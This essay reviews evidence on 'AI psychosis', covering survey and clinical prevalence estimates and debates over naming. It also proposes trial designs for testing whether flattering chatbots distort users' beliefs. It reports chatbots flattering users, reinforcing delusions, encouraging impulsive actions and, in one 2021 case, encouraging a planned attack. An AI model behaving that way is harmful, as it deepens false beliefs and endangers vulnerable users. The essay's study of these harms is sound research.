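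The name has also spread faster than the evidence. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis. Six were conceptual, and the seventh tested chatbots on simulated users.

### Five rates from one survey

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, made an early attempt to estimate how common AI psychosis is. For Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, he surveyed 4,156 readers who didn't know the subject in advance. He asked whether they, their family, their co-workers or their 100 closest friends had shown signs of AI psychosis.

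Only 1.7% said yes, and they reported 77 cases. Alexander assumed that each respondent had about 150 such people in their life, or 623,400 in total, which gives a rate of 1 in 8,000. Since chatbots had been popular for only about a year, he treated this as a yearly rate and rounded it to 1 in 10,000.

He then sorted the 66 cases that respondents had described clearly enough. The table applies his categories to all 77 cases, assuming that the other 11 were similar. Each row adds a condition to the one above.

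| Who counts as a case | Cases out of 66 | Approximate yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone the respondent reported | 66 | 1 in 8,000 |
| Leaving out people who did not seem psychotic at all, such as those in a chatbot romance | 60 | 1 in 9,000 |
| No earlier psychotic illness | 41 | 1 in 13,000 |
| No other known risk factor, such as drug use | 22 | 1 in 24,000 |
| Now fully psychotic | 6 | 1 in 89,000 |

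Alexander rounds the last rate to 1 in 100,000. The same answers give rates that differ by a factor of about eleven, depending on the definition. The strictest rate is also imprecise because it is based on six cases. Given sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 240,000.

To check the method, Alexander also asked how many people close to the respondents had an identical twin or were called Michael. The resulting estimates were close to the true rates (0.3% against 0.4% for twins, and 1.2% against 1.3% for Michaels). This supports his assumption of 150 people, but people can know their friends' names much more easily than their private convictions.

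Sixteen of the 66 people in the survey had no known risk factor and had become merely "crackpottish". Some had taken up crystals or amateur mathematics and otherwise lived normally. These sixteen are the closest in the survey to subclinical cases, but their number is a poor guide to how common such cases are, because friends notice a sudden passion for crystals more readily than an overconfident self-diagnosis.

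Friends can also mistake the cause. Alexander has a relative, happily married and retired from a successful business, who believes that evolution works through quantum mechanics. The relative had neglected the theory for years but has returned to it with the help of chatbots. Alexander writes that he would have thought a chatbot had caused the belief if he had known the relative less well.

### Twenty-eight patients at Vanderbilt

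Counts based on medical records don't rely on friends' impressions. In October 2026 a team at Vanderbilt University Medical Center published a count covering 215,712 people who had received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. The team classified 28 of them, or 1 in 7,700, as having AI psychosis, defined as psychosis linked with chatbot use (*AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode*, Psychiatric News, 2026). Including another 28 who had delusions about AI but no recorded use of it would have doubled the rate.

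The Vanderbilt rate is almost the same as Alexander's 1 in 8,000, but the two do not confirm each other because Alexander estimated a yearly rate for the general public, while the Vanderbilt team counted cases among psychiatric patients over more than three years. If those cases were spread evenly over the period, the yearly rate was about 1 in 26,000 patients. That is about a third of Alexander's rate, although one would expect psychiatric patients to have a higher rate than the public.

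A friend can report anything that looks strange, but a patient could enter the Vanderbilt count only if chatbots came up at an appointment and a clinician wrote it down. According to Kommersant's *Как прошло исследование о влиянии ИИ на психику* (2026), the team selected 187 episodes from 73 people's records that mentioned AI use. Many more than 73 of the 215,712 patients must have used a chatbot in those years.

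The team also judged that the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 64% of the 28 patients and was the subject of the delusion in 21%. If each patient fell into only one category, the chatbot could have set off the psychosis in at most four, or about 1 in 54,000 patients. But 61% of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, so chatbots may have mostly worsened illnesses that had only just begun. Julia Sheffield, one of the investigators, told Psychiatric News that people at this stage are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them.

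Twenty-four of the 28 cases appeared after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, in May 2024. If cases had been spread evenly over the study period, about 16 would have appeared after that date. Harm from sycophancy may have contributed to the excess, but chatbots also gained many users over those years, and clinicians who had read about AI psychosis in 2025 were more likely to ask about it.

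### Raters who disagreed about delusions

The 185 reports of harm in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* have no denominator because they came from people who chose to write to the Human Line Project between August 2025 and February 2026. Two raters with clinical experience read each report, and a third settled their disagreements. They coded delusions as present in 102 of the reports.

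Kappa ranged from 0.44 to 0.80 for most of the paper's codes. The 0.80 was for loss of sleep, which is easy to recognize in a written account. For delusions, kappa was 0.52. The two raters agreed on 70.8% of the reports, compared with about 39% expected by chance. They disagreed on about 54 reports, so the total of 102 depends heavily on the third rater. Some of these disagreements may have been slight, because "possibly mentioned" was one of the answers.

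Agreement was worse, at 0.35, on whether a report described the first appearance of a new mental illness, which is the judgement the strictest definition of AI psychosis depends on. People who have lost insight rarely know it, and relatives and other observers mentioned loss of insight more often than users did when writing about themselves, by 38 percentage points.

A Danish review of psychiatric notes used an even broader definition. Olisaeloka and colleagues report that the review found 38 patients harmed by chatbot use, most commonly through delusions, suicidality or self-harm. This total can't be added to or compared with the Vanderbilt team's 28 cases, because the Danish review could include a patient who had self-harmed without being psychotic, whom the Vanderbilt team would not have counted.

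### Misnomer or useful shorthand?

Nielsen and Osler think the label groups together conditions that doctors need to distinguish. People with schizophrenia, delusional disorder or Alzheimer's disease may all believe that the neighbours are spying on them, but each condition may need different treatment. People who believe that a chatbot is divine may likewise have different conditions and need different treatments.

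They also doubt that the condition is new. An account from 1810 describes James Tilly Matthews, who believed that a machine called an "air loom" was influencing him. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, also think AI psychosis is unlikely to be a new diagnostic entity. They add that chatbots answer back, an important difference from books and films.

*Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* argues for treating the condition as distinct because someone with schizophrenia typically hears a voice that isn't there, whereas a chatbot user reads real words and gives them a delusional meaning. But patients who think a newsreader is sending them messages also misinterpret real words, so this contrast does not separate chatbots from television. A more plausible distinction is that a chatbot can develop the delusion in its replies.

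The alternative name "AI-induced psychosis" adds a claim about cause. Nielsen and Osler compare it to "job loss psychosis", a name that would caricature how people fall ill. They suggest that if chatbots could make healthy people psychotic, we would be seeing many more cases. Torous, who treats psychosis, says he expected a wave of patients that never came.

This argument is evidence against a large effect but not a small one. Roughly 25 people in 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year. Alexander's strict rate of 1 in 100,000 would increase that by about 4%, which no single clinic would notice.

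Nielsen and Osler propose "existential drift" instead of a diagnosis. The term describes a gradual change in what feels real and ordinary to a person. Other people normally keep us in a shared world by seeing things differently and correcting us. A chatbot feels like another person but has no viewpoint of its own, so a user can seem to have company while withdrawing into a private world. On their account, this can happen without psychosis or delusion.

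The idea describes a mild harm that psychiatric terms don't cover, but nobody has yet measured it. It overlaps only partly with belief distortion. A woman might feel increasingly cut off from the reality her friends share while still judging factual claims as well as ever, and someone else might badly overestimate her business plan without feeling at all disconnected from other people.

Defenders of the term "AI psychosis" mostly treat it as shorthand. Hudon and Stip use it as a descriptive label but reject it as a diagnosis, and Olisaeloka and colleagues call it provisional. In *Delusions by design?*, Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) use the more cautious phrase "AI-associated delusions", which names the symptom and leaves the cause open.

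### Four roles for a chatbot

Torous and two co-authors divide cases by what the chatbot did:

- As a catalyst, it triggers psychosis in someone with no history of it.
- As an amplifier, it worsens symptoms in someone with a documented history of psychosis or delusions.
- As a co-author, it helps to develop a story that leads to risky action. In 2021, for example, a chatbot encouraged a young man who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle intending to kill the Queen.
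- As an object, it is what the delusion is about.

Torous would like clinicians to ask whether the AI was the catalyst instead of whether a case is AI psychosis. This is a better question because the answer helps predict what will happen if the chatbot is taken away. Taking it away will probably not stop the illness in someone who is developing schizophrenia and comes to believe the chatbot has supernatural powers, but it may help a great deal if a chatbot romance is keeping a previously stable patient awake every night.

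Assigning these roles to patients is harder than defining them. At Vanderbilt, 17 of the 28 patients were in their first episode and the team classed the chatbot as an amplifier in 18, so at least seven patients were in both groups. A first-episode patient is unlikely to have the documented history that Torous requires for an amplifier case. The Vanderbilt team appears to have used "amplifier" for any worsening of existing symptoms. Under Torous's definition, some of these cases might fit no role or might even count as catalyst cases.

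None of the four roles was meant for people who never become psychotic. Researchers could still use the distinction between starting a belief and strengthening one. It would separate a user who first heard of a miracle supplement through a chatbot from one who already took it and asked the chatbot for reassurance.

### Companionship as a symptom

Blease (2026) argues in *AI Psychosis or Friendship?* that critics apply a double standard to the mildest cases under the label. Friends take our side, praise us selectively and soften their objections, and psychologists generally regard this bias as good for us. When a chatbot does the same, people treat it as a sign of illness in the user. Nielsen and Osler similarly compare affection for chatbots to mourning a film character, which nobody diagnoses as illness because the film was made to produce that feeling.

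The comparison with friendship is a good reason not to treat affection or reassurance as evidence of harm, but it does not show that friends and chatbots affect beliefs in the same way. A friend gets bored, has other friends and sees what happens when a bad plan fails, while a chatbot will discuss the plan at any hour and as often as the user wants. Blease accepts that there is a risk and proposes "epistemic braking", which means designing chatbots to stay supportive while encouraging users to doubt and think critically. Researchers could test whether friends or chatbots distort beliefs more by giving both the same tests of accuracy and self-correction.

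### What happened to attenuated psychosis syndrome

Psychiatrists had a similar dispute about naming a mild condition well before chatbots. During preparation of the DSM-5, an American Psychiatric Association work group proposed a diagnosis for people whose psychotic symptoms were too weak or infrequent for a psychotic disorder. *Values and DSM-5* (Gonçalves, Dantas and Banzato, 2016) describes what happened to the proposal.

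Attenuated psychosis syndrome was first called "psychosis risk syndrome". Critics said that name was premature and confusing, since these patients already needed help with their current symptoms, whether or not they later developed psychosis. The work group then renamed the syndrome and presented it as a disorder in its own right. Supporters, including the patients' organization NAMI, hoped that an official diagnosis would bring earlier treatment, and some also expected insurance payments and research money.

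Allen Frances, who had led the work on the previous edition, considered the diagnosis the worst proposal for the new one. He expected doctors to prescribe antipsychotic drugs to young people, most of whom would never become psychotic. These drugs can cause weight gain and raise the risk of heart disease. Field trials did not show that the diagnosis was reliable in ordinary clinics. The association put it in Section III of the manual, among conditions that need further study.

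Most people who meet the criteria for high risk of psychosis appear not to develop it within ten years. *Clinical prediction model for transition to psychosis* cites a meta-analysis in which 14% of such people had developed psychosis after one year, 25% after three and 29% after four, with an estimated 35% after ten.

Those 65 people are false positives if the label was meant to predict psychosis, but it may have been accurate for all of them if it was meant to describe their present difficulties. A name like "subclinical AI psychosis" would imply both the prediction and the description, and no study has followed overconfident chatbot users to see how many become psychotic. "Subclinical belief distortion" avoids the prediction because it describes only how a person's beliefs have already changed, though some readers will still take "subclinical" to mean the low end of an illness.

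The threshold for diagnosing a condition can also change after the condition is named. *What is a mental disorder?* compares attenuated psychosis with high cholesterol. Doctors lowered the level that counted as high when statins became available, and lowered it again when statins became cheap. They had evidence that treatment reduced the danger. There was much less evidence for treating attenuated psychosis, and there is none for treating mild belief distortion.

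### Stigma

Psychosis also carries far more stigma than high cholesterol. The work group on attenuated psychosis cited the counter-argument that stigma comes mainly from how people behave, not from the diagnosis. This is less convincing for people whose behaviour is ordinary. Colleagues may find a man boring if he is too sure of his theory of gravity, but they will see him very differently once they hear that he has a form of psychosis.

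Nielsen and Osler worry that users will hide their attachment to a chatbot from friends and doctors, the people best placed to notice if something is going wrong. Concealment would also bias research. Users who have become convinced of something odd have a reason to understate their belief or decline to take part if they know a survey is about "AI psychosis". A survey about how people use chatbots to make decisions gives them less reason to do either.

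A label for wrong but non-psychotic beliefs can also be used against people. *"Early Psychosis" as a mirror of biologist controversies* (Rzesnitzek, 2013) traces a long series of names for mild states, including "latent", "masked" and "sluggish" schizophrenia. Soviet psychiatrists used the diagnosis of "sluggish schizophrenia" to confine dissidents. Nobody has proposed confining chatbot users, but telling someone "you have AI psychosis" is already a convenient way to dismiss their argument.

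### Addicted to friends

Questionnaires can classify ordinary behavior as a disorder, as has already happened in research on social media. Many scales for "social media addiction" adapt the signs of drug addiction. Respondents report how often they think about social media, use it to forget their problems, feel restless without it or neglect other things because of it. Anyone who reports enough of these signs counts as addicted.

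In 2021 Liam Satchell and colleagues satirized the method. They took items from social media addiction scales, replaced social media with spending time with friends, and gave the result to 807 people. Under the usual scoring rules, 69% qualified as addicted to their friends. The new scale also passed the standard checks, with scores that were fairly stable over four weeks and correlated with personality traits in plausible ways.

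The signs of addiction mean something different when the activity is good for people. A woman who looks forward to seeing her friends, cheers up in their company and misses them when she is away is not ill. Consistent scores do not show that a scale measures addiction, because it could be measuring sociability just as consistently. In 2025 Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux raised similar doubts about "ChatGPT addiction", warning against treating heavy use as a disorder without good evidence that it does harm.

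A belief-distortion scale could fail in the same way. Suppose respondents were asked whether they often discuss their ideas with a chatbot, feel more confident afterwards and return to it when others disagree. A doctoral student who uses a chatbot to improve a sound thesis could answer yes to all three. Replacing "a chatbot" with "my supervisor" would test for this problem. If most doctoral students then scored as disordered, the scale would be measuring reliance on advice.

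### Counting harm before agreeing on a name

Supporters of early naming have a serious reply, which is that people are losing jobs, marriages and savings while experts argue over definitions, and nobody is counting them. Nielsen and Osler, despite their objections, concede that a provocative name draws attention and puts pressure on companies. They mention that OpenAI made ChatGPT less agreeable after public criticism, although it restored some friendliness when users complained.

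Epidemiologists have often counted cases before they understood a disease. American officials published a definition of AIDS in 1982, before anyone had identified the virus that causes it, and this let them track the epidemic. When they widened the definition in 1993, the number of cases reported that year more than doubled. Anyone unaware of the change would have mistaken the increase for a sharp rise in the disease itself.

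A provisional definition is therefore useful if it is dated and earlier counts can be recalculated when it changes. This requires recording the details of each case as well as whether it met the definition. Alexander could give both a loose and a strict rate because he had asked for descriptions. If he had recorded only "yes" or "no", readers would have had to accept or reject a single figure.

Drug safety offers a way to collect such details. A doctor whose patient has liver failure after taking a new drug can report it without inventing a disease or proving that the drug was responsible. Hudon and Stip propose a similar system for psychiatric events involving AI. For milder harm, a report could record:

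- what the person came to believe and how sure they are;
- what evidence they had, and whether anyone has checked it;
- what the chatbot said;
- what they believed before, and any earlier illness;
- what the belief has cost them.

Researchers could later sort these reports by any definition, including ones nobody has thought of yet. But like the 185 reports, they would have no denominator.

### Degrees or cases?

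In a study that tests everyone, researchers can avoid the diagnostic question by treating overconfidence as a matter of degree. Suppose the gap between confidence and accuracy averages 10 percentage points among people without a chatbot, with a standard deviation of 15. If researchers called anyone above 35 points a case, about 5% of people would qualify. If a chatbot then raised everyone's gap by three points, the share of cases would rise to about 7%, and the other 93% of users would count as unaffected even though they had also become more overconfident.

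The cut-off also wastes information. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, a study comparing the average gaps would need about 390 people in each group, while one comparing the numbers of cases would need about 1,600.

Continuous scores have weaknesses too. A three-point rise may be too small to matter, and, as with the three-week trial, an average can hide a badly affected minority. Doctors also have to decide whether to treat a patient, and regulators have to decide which incidents a company must report, so both need a cutoff. Researchers can meet these needs by publishing the full range of scores along with the number of people past a cutoff fixed in advance. They can describe that cutoff as "a gap of more than 35 points" without giving the people above it a diagnosis.

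## How a study could show that chatbots cause the harm

To show that chatbots distort beliefs, researchers need to randomly assign people to use one or not, ask them questions with known answers, and ask again after they have stopped using it. None of the trials that followed chatbot users for weeks has done all three. The trial described here is hypothetical, but earlier studies have used most of its parts.

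### A six-week trial

The researchers recruit about 10,000 adults who already use a chatbot at least once a week. They advertise the study as research on how people learn about a new subject, because mentioning delusions would attract some people and put others off. Everyone installs a browser extension that blocks ordinary AI assistants for six weeks. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar extension to block 36 web addresses.

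Direct questions about past diagnoses screen out people who have had psychosis or mania, and anyone currently in crisis. A PQ-B threshold of 20 would exclude more than a quarter of young adults, most of them needlessly. Screening protects participants, but the results then won't apply to the people most at risk.

Each participant chooses a subject on which mistakes do little harm, such as how memory works or how animals behave. For each subject, the researchers have 60 true-or-false claims with well-established answers. A computer picks 30 at random for a participant's first survey and keeps the other 30 for the last. Participants judge each claim and say how sure they are, from 50% to 100%. They have too little time to look anything up.

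The primary outcome is overconfidence in the last survey, measured as average confidence minus the percentage of claims judged correctly. Someone who is 82% confident on average and judges 20 of the 30 claims correctly scores about 15 points. The researchers name this outcome in advance because if they tested twenty outcomes at the usual 5% threshold, they would find one significant difference on average even if the chatbot had no effect.

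For four weeks, participants spend 15 minutes every weekday on their subject, or five hours in total. They return to the same few questions, and the chatbots remember earlier sessions, because a spiral needs time to develop. Then the sessions stop, and the blocker stays on for two more weeks. Participants take the last survey at the end of those two weeks, to avoid measuring a burst of confidence that fades once the conversations end.

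### What to compare the chatbot with

Researchers randomly assign each participant to one of five groups. One group talks to a flattering chatbot, and each of the other four helps answer a different question about that chatbot.

| Comparison group | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | Whether flattery does the damage, leaving out any harm that all chatbots share |
| Search engine | Whether talking to the chatbot is worse than looking things up |
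| Human adviser | Whether the chatbot is worse than a person |
| No assigned help | Whether people would have been better off without the chatbot |

The main comparison is with people who are assigned no help, because the harm is defined relative to what would have happened without the chatbot. These people may still read books or ask friends, as they normally would. If another group is assigned a search engine, its AI summaries need to be switched off, or that group will be using a language model too.

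Human advisers take the most time of any comparison, at nearly 10,000 hours of conversation for a full-sized group, but they can change how readers interpret a result. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared both chatbots and people against a placebo. Chatbots raised an index of support for immigration by 0.363 and people raised it by 0.349, a difference that could easily be chance. Without the human group, readers might have thought that chatbots had a persuasive power that people lack.

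The flattering chatbot should be no more flattering than products people can already use. The reason is mainly ethical, but more flattery might not have a stronger effect anyway. Kirk and colleagues tested five degrees of friendliness and found that people became most attached to a moderately friendly model, not the friendliest. They also rated 100 commercial models on the same scale, where 1 was their friendliest setting, and placed the median 2025 release at 0.28. Researchers could rate commercial models for flattery in the same way and match the study's chatbot to them.

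Participants can also change how much flattery they receive. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, imagine a therapist and an internet troll whom researchers assign to the same rude chatbot. The therapist's replies make the chatbot less rude, while the troll trades insults with it. Likewise, one person given a flattering chatbot may ask it for objections and another may ask for praise. If the second person ends up more overconfident, the cause may be a trait that also led them to ask for praise. Researchers should therefore compare the randomly assigned groups, not people who received different amounts of flattery.

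Every group also needs to take the same surveys. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people with a chatbot answered questions far more often than people without one. Rating one's certainty a dozen times might itself change it. Even the first survey could make people more careful, so a random tenth of each group could skip it. If they score the same at the end as the rest of their group, the first survey probably had little effect.

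### A test by someone other than the chatbot

After the last survey, a research assistant who doesn't know which group the participant was in calls them to test self-correction. The caller presents good evidence against a mistake the participant made confidently in the first survey, such as thinking that memory works like a video recording. The caller also presents a weak argument against something the participant got right. The participant rates both claims before and after hearing the arguments.

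Suppose a woman's confidence in a mistaken belief falls by 40 points and her confidence in a correct belief falls by 5. Her score is the difference, 35. A man whose confidence in both falls by 40 points scores zero, because he is only being agreeable. If the chatbot presented the evidence, the test would partly measure how much people had come to trust it.

The researchers choose both claims before they assign the groups. If they chose mistakes from the last survey, they might test one group on hard-to-correct mistakes and another on easy ones, because some groups would already have corrected the easy ones. A participant who has dropped the original mistake by the time of the call has little left to correct, so the researchers should also compare how accurate each group's beliefs are at the end.

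### How many people?

The number of people needed in each group to detect a standardised difference d is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 from an 80% chance of detecting the effect (80% power). For d = 0.1, the formula gives about 1,570 participants per group. If overconfidence has a standard deviation of 15 points, a trial of this size could detect an average rise of 1.5 points. To allow for a fifth of participants dropping out, the trial would need to recruit about 1,960 people per group, or 9,800 in total.

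For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, with a probability of p₁ in one group and p₂ in the other, the formula is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

| Effect to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| Average shift of d = 0.2 | 390 |
| Average shift of d = 0.1 | 1,570 |
| Average shift of d = 0.05 | 6,280 |
| Cases double from 1 to 2 in 100 | 2,300 |
| Cases double from 1 to 2 in 1,000 | 23,500 |
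| Cases double from 1 to 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 |

Studies of rare outcomes need such large groups because almost everyone in them is unaffected. Among 235,000 people, a risk of 1 in 10,000 produces about 24 cases, and twice that risk produces 47. Zhao and colleagues paid $22.25 to each person who completed all the surveys. At that rate, the surveys for two groups of 235,000 would cost over $10 million. Those 470,000 people would be about one in a thousand of the 500 million who used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A chatbot company could run a trial of this size, but a university almost certainly couldn't.

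### Stopping rules and debriefing

Some participants may need to stop early. If someone mentions going days without sleep, abandoning medication, self-harm or spending heavily on an idea, the session ends and a clinician calls them. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a "Report Harm" button, which participants used only to report technical problems. That is reassuring, but a person who is content with a false belief has no reason to press it, so someone also needs to check the conversations.

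An independent board compares serious events between the groups and can halt the whole trial. If it checked five times at the 5% threshold, it would have about a 14% chance of a false alarm, which may be an acceptable risk for the sake of safety. The board should not stop the trial merely because overconfidence looks high, because stopping at a high point tends to exaggerate the effect.

After the assistant's call, the researchers tell participants how their chatbot was set up and go through the claims they got wrong. They wait until then because debriefing people right after the sessions, though kinder, would correct the beliefs that the last survey is supposed to measure. The delay is easier to justify for false beliefs about animal behaviour than about cancer treatment. The same caution means the trial could show that a chatbot left people lastingly overconfident, but not that anyone lost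 savings or friends as a result.

### Paying people to stop

If an ethics committee won't let researchers assign people a flattering chatbot, researchers can pay existing users to take a break from chatbots. Zhao and colleagues assigned 625 ChatGPT users to avoid AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and paid them $40 a week. The one-day group had also agreed to stop and gone through the same process. People on the longer break became slightly less lonely than the others (by 0.10 standard deviations), and were still less lonely two weeks after it ended. The trial did not measure whether their beliefs became more accurate.

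A break from chatbots can reveal harm only if the harm starts to wear off during the break. If a chatbot convinced a man of a false theory last spring, he may be just as convinced after two weeks without it. He would score the same whether or not he took the break. Finding no difference between people who took a break and people who didn't would therefore be weak evidence that chatbots are safe.

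The result also depends on what people do instead of using the chatbot. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), tens of thousands of users took breaks from Facebook or Instagram for one or six weeks before the 2020 American election. People who gave up Facebook for the longer period spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it, but only 9 fewer minutes on phone apps overall, because they mostly moved to other apps. Someone who gives up ChatGPT might likewise turn to a search engine, a relative or a chatbot that the blocker doesn't cover.

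The Facebook experiment also measured beliefs (Allcott and Gentzkow, 2024, *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election*). Leaving Facebook had no significant effect on an overall index of knowledge. People who left knew less about general news, but they may also have believed less misinformation. A chatbot could have similarly mixed effects, so a break study should report beliefs the chatbot is likely to improve separately from those it is likely to distort.

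People who accept payment to go without AI or social media are unusual. Fewer than 1% of the users Meta invited took part in the Facebook and Instagram experiments. Of the 7,900 people Zhao and colleagues screened, 1,250 met their conditions, which included accepting $40 a week to go without AI. Someone deep in a delusional spiral would probably refuse.

### When more people leave one group than the other

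In the chatbot trial, 85.9% of people on the long break finished the final survey, compared with 74.3% of those on the short break. The long break came with an $80 bonus and the short one with $5.71, so people on the short break had less reason to stay. The people who left may differ from those who finished, which may also have been true in the number puzzle.

The economist David Lee proposed a way to calculate how much this could matter. About 14% of the finishers on the long break are "extra", meaning they would have left if they had been on the short one. Because nobody knows which ones they are, the researchers can remove the 14% with the highest scores and recalculate the average, then repeat this with the 14% with the lowest scores removed instead. If the scores follow a bell curve, this moves the average by about 0.25 standard deviations in either direction, which is more than twice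 the effect on loneliness.

That is the worst case. Zhao and colleagues reweighted their data to account for who had dropped out and found similar effects, though reweighting corrects only for differences the researchers recorded. In the Facebook experiment, the two groups' completion rates differed by only about two percentage points, and the improvement in mood of 0.06 standard deviations passed Lee's test. Paying both groups the same for completing the surveys, and paying separately for the break, might reduce such gaps.

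### Encouraging people to start

Researchers can also leave the choice to participants but give a random half of them a push, such as a free subscription and weekly reminders. Suppose 60% of the encouraged group use a chatbot regularly, compared with 20% of the others, and the encouraged group ends up 2 points more overconfident on average. Encouragement changed the behaviour of only 40% of people. If it affected nobody else, those 40% must account for the whole 2 points, so the effect among them is

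2 / (0.60 − 0.20) = 5 points.

This is called an instrumental-variable estimate. It avoids the usual problem of comparing users with non-users, because chance alone decides who gets the encouragement.

Medical researchers used the same method in *Directional AI Advice* (2026). They gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot, but only 17.1% used it. They estimated that using the chatbot had about five times as large an effect as being offered it, and that using it made diagnostic tests 16.1 percentage points more likely.

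The calculation assumes that encouragement affects beliefs only by increasing use. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a study of customer-service workers at Alibaba, raises the concern that access to an AI assistant could affect workers even when they ignore its suggestions. If reminders about clever technology made everyone who received them half a point more confident, including people who never opened the chatbot, the true effect of using it would be 1.5/0.4, or 3.75 points. Dividing by 0.4 multiplies any such error by 2.5.

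It also assumes that the reminders don't lead anyone to use a chatbot less. A few people might stop using one because the reminders annoyed them, which would distort the estimate.

Even if both assumptions hold, the 5-point estimate applies only to people who used a chatbot because they were encouraged to. It doesn't cover the 20% who would have used one anyway, who are probably the keenest users and may include most of those at risk of a spiral.

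Weak encouragement also requires many more participants. With a standard deviation of 15 points, detecting the 2-point difference takes about 880 people per group. If encouragement raised use by only 17 percentage points, the same 5-point effect among users would produce a 0.85-point difference between the groups, and detecting it would take about 4,900 people per group.

### When a new model arrives in stages

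Companies often release a feature in some places before others. Change.org, a petition website, gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia got it. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used the Australian users as a comparison group. Researchers could study a more flattering model in the same way if a company released it in some places first.

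Suppose average overconfidence rises from 10 to 13 points in countries that get the new model, and from 9 to 10 in countries still waiting for it. The increase is 3 points in the first group and 1 in the second, so the estimated effect of the model is 2 points. This method, called difference-in-differences, allows the groups to start at different levels. It assumes that without the new model, overconfidence would have risen by the same amount in both groups.

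That assumption often fails. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compared forums that answer factual questions with forums where people seek support from others. The two kinds of forum had begun to diverge before ChatGPT came out, by about as much as the effects the researchers were looking for. If the countries in the example had already been drifting apart by one point over each period of the same length, only half of the 2-point effect would be real.

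A ban can serve the same purpose in reverse. Italy banned ChatGPT on 31 March 2023 and later allowed it again, and *Beyond Code* (2025) compared software developers there with developers in France or Portugal. Two opposite changes are a useful check, because a passing trend is unlikely to change direction both when the ban starts and when it ends. But lasting distortion might not reverse during a ban either, since people could keep their beliefs after losing access to the chatbot.

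A staggered release can help researchers estimate a product's effects, even years later. Allcott and colleagues cite research on colleges that gained access to Facebook at different times in 2004 and 2005, which estimated that Facebook worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. A chatbot company could improve on this by randomly choosing which users get an update first, so that the groups would not otherwise differ on average.

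### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI accidentally created a natural experiment on sycophancy in spring 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company began releasing a new version of GPT-4o on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the old version on 28 April, which took about 24 hours.

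Suppose a polling company had given ChatGPT users a weekly quiz with confidence ratings that spring. Researchers could compare their scores before, during and after the update, with people who preferred other chatbots as the comparison group. The model changed for millions of people who had not asked for it, so the change can't reflect their preference for flattery.

However, the flattering version was fully in place for only two or three days before OpenAI changed its instructions. Because the chatbot had half a billion weekly users, researchers could in principle detect a tiny effect, but a news event or a change in who answered the quiz that weekend could easily produce a difference of the same size.

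The update also changed several things at once. OpenAI mentions changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. Fresher data might have made answers more accurate while flattery made users more confident. People soon complained about the flattery, so some users may have become warier of the chatbot just as it became more persuasive.

The rollback is of limited help in showing whether the update caused lasting distortion. If overconfidence rose on Friday and fell again by Wednesday, the update would be a likely cause, but the effect would be too brief to count as lasting. If overconfidence stayed high, the cause could be the update or an unrelated trend. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that free users got the old version back first and paying users were due to get it later the same day. A gap of some hours is too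 short for the two groups' beliefs to diverge measurably.

OpenAI had a better opportunity before the launch, when it tried the update on a small number of users in an A/B test. In such a test, a company randomly gives some people a new version and others the old one. OpenAI recorded users' ratings, preferences and patterns of use, and the results looked good. If it had also asked both groups a few questions with known answers, the same test would have examined whether the update affected their beliefs.

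The switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in August 2025 was a more lasting change, but people could partly undo it. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* recounts that loud complaints from users led OpenAI's chief executive to announce the return of GPT-4o for paying users. Those who went back to it chose to, probably because they were attached to it, so comparing them with people who stayed on GPT-5 would no longer be a fair test.

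*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) limited the influence of later events by studying posts from the first 48 hours after the switch from GPT-4o. About 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones expressed attachment to the old model. These figures cover only people who cared enough to post, and it is unknown how the majority who didn't post felt. The posts also don't show whether anyone's judgement improved after the old model was gone.

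### Treating a cohort as a trial

The cheapest option is to follow people who choose for themselves whether to use a chatbot. Epidemiologists can make such a study more rigorous through target trial emulation, in which they first write down the trial they would have liked to run, then select people and analyse their data as if they had been in it. For chatbots, researchers would find people who had never used one, note who started in a given month, match them with similar people who didn't, and follow both groups from that month.

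Following everyone from a fixed starting point, including those who quit, prevents a common mistake. Suppose 100 people start using a chatbot, and their average overconfidence is 10 points. After three months, 40 have noticed the flattery, quit, and become more careful, and their average is 7. The other 60 still use it and average 12. The average for all 100 is still 10, so starting had no overall effect. But if researchers compared only the 60 current users with people who had never used a chatbot, who also average 10, they would conclude that chatbots add 2 points.

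*Living with AI Companions* (2026) sensibly kept participants who had stopped using their chatbot. They made up 108 of the 439 users who gave valid answers at follow-up, and their current use was recorded as zero. But this coding doesn't distinguish people who quit because they recognized that the chatbot was flattering them from people whose subscriptions ran out.

Matching works only if researchers have measured everything that affects both chatbot use and beliefs. Reverse causation is the hardest problem. A woman who has become certain that her employer is cheating her may start using a chatbot to prepare her case. It will look as if the chatbot made her certain, unless the researchers measured her certainty just before she started using it.

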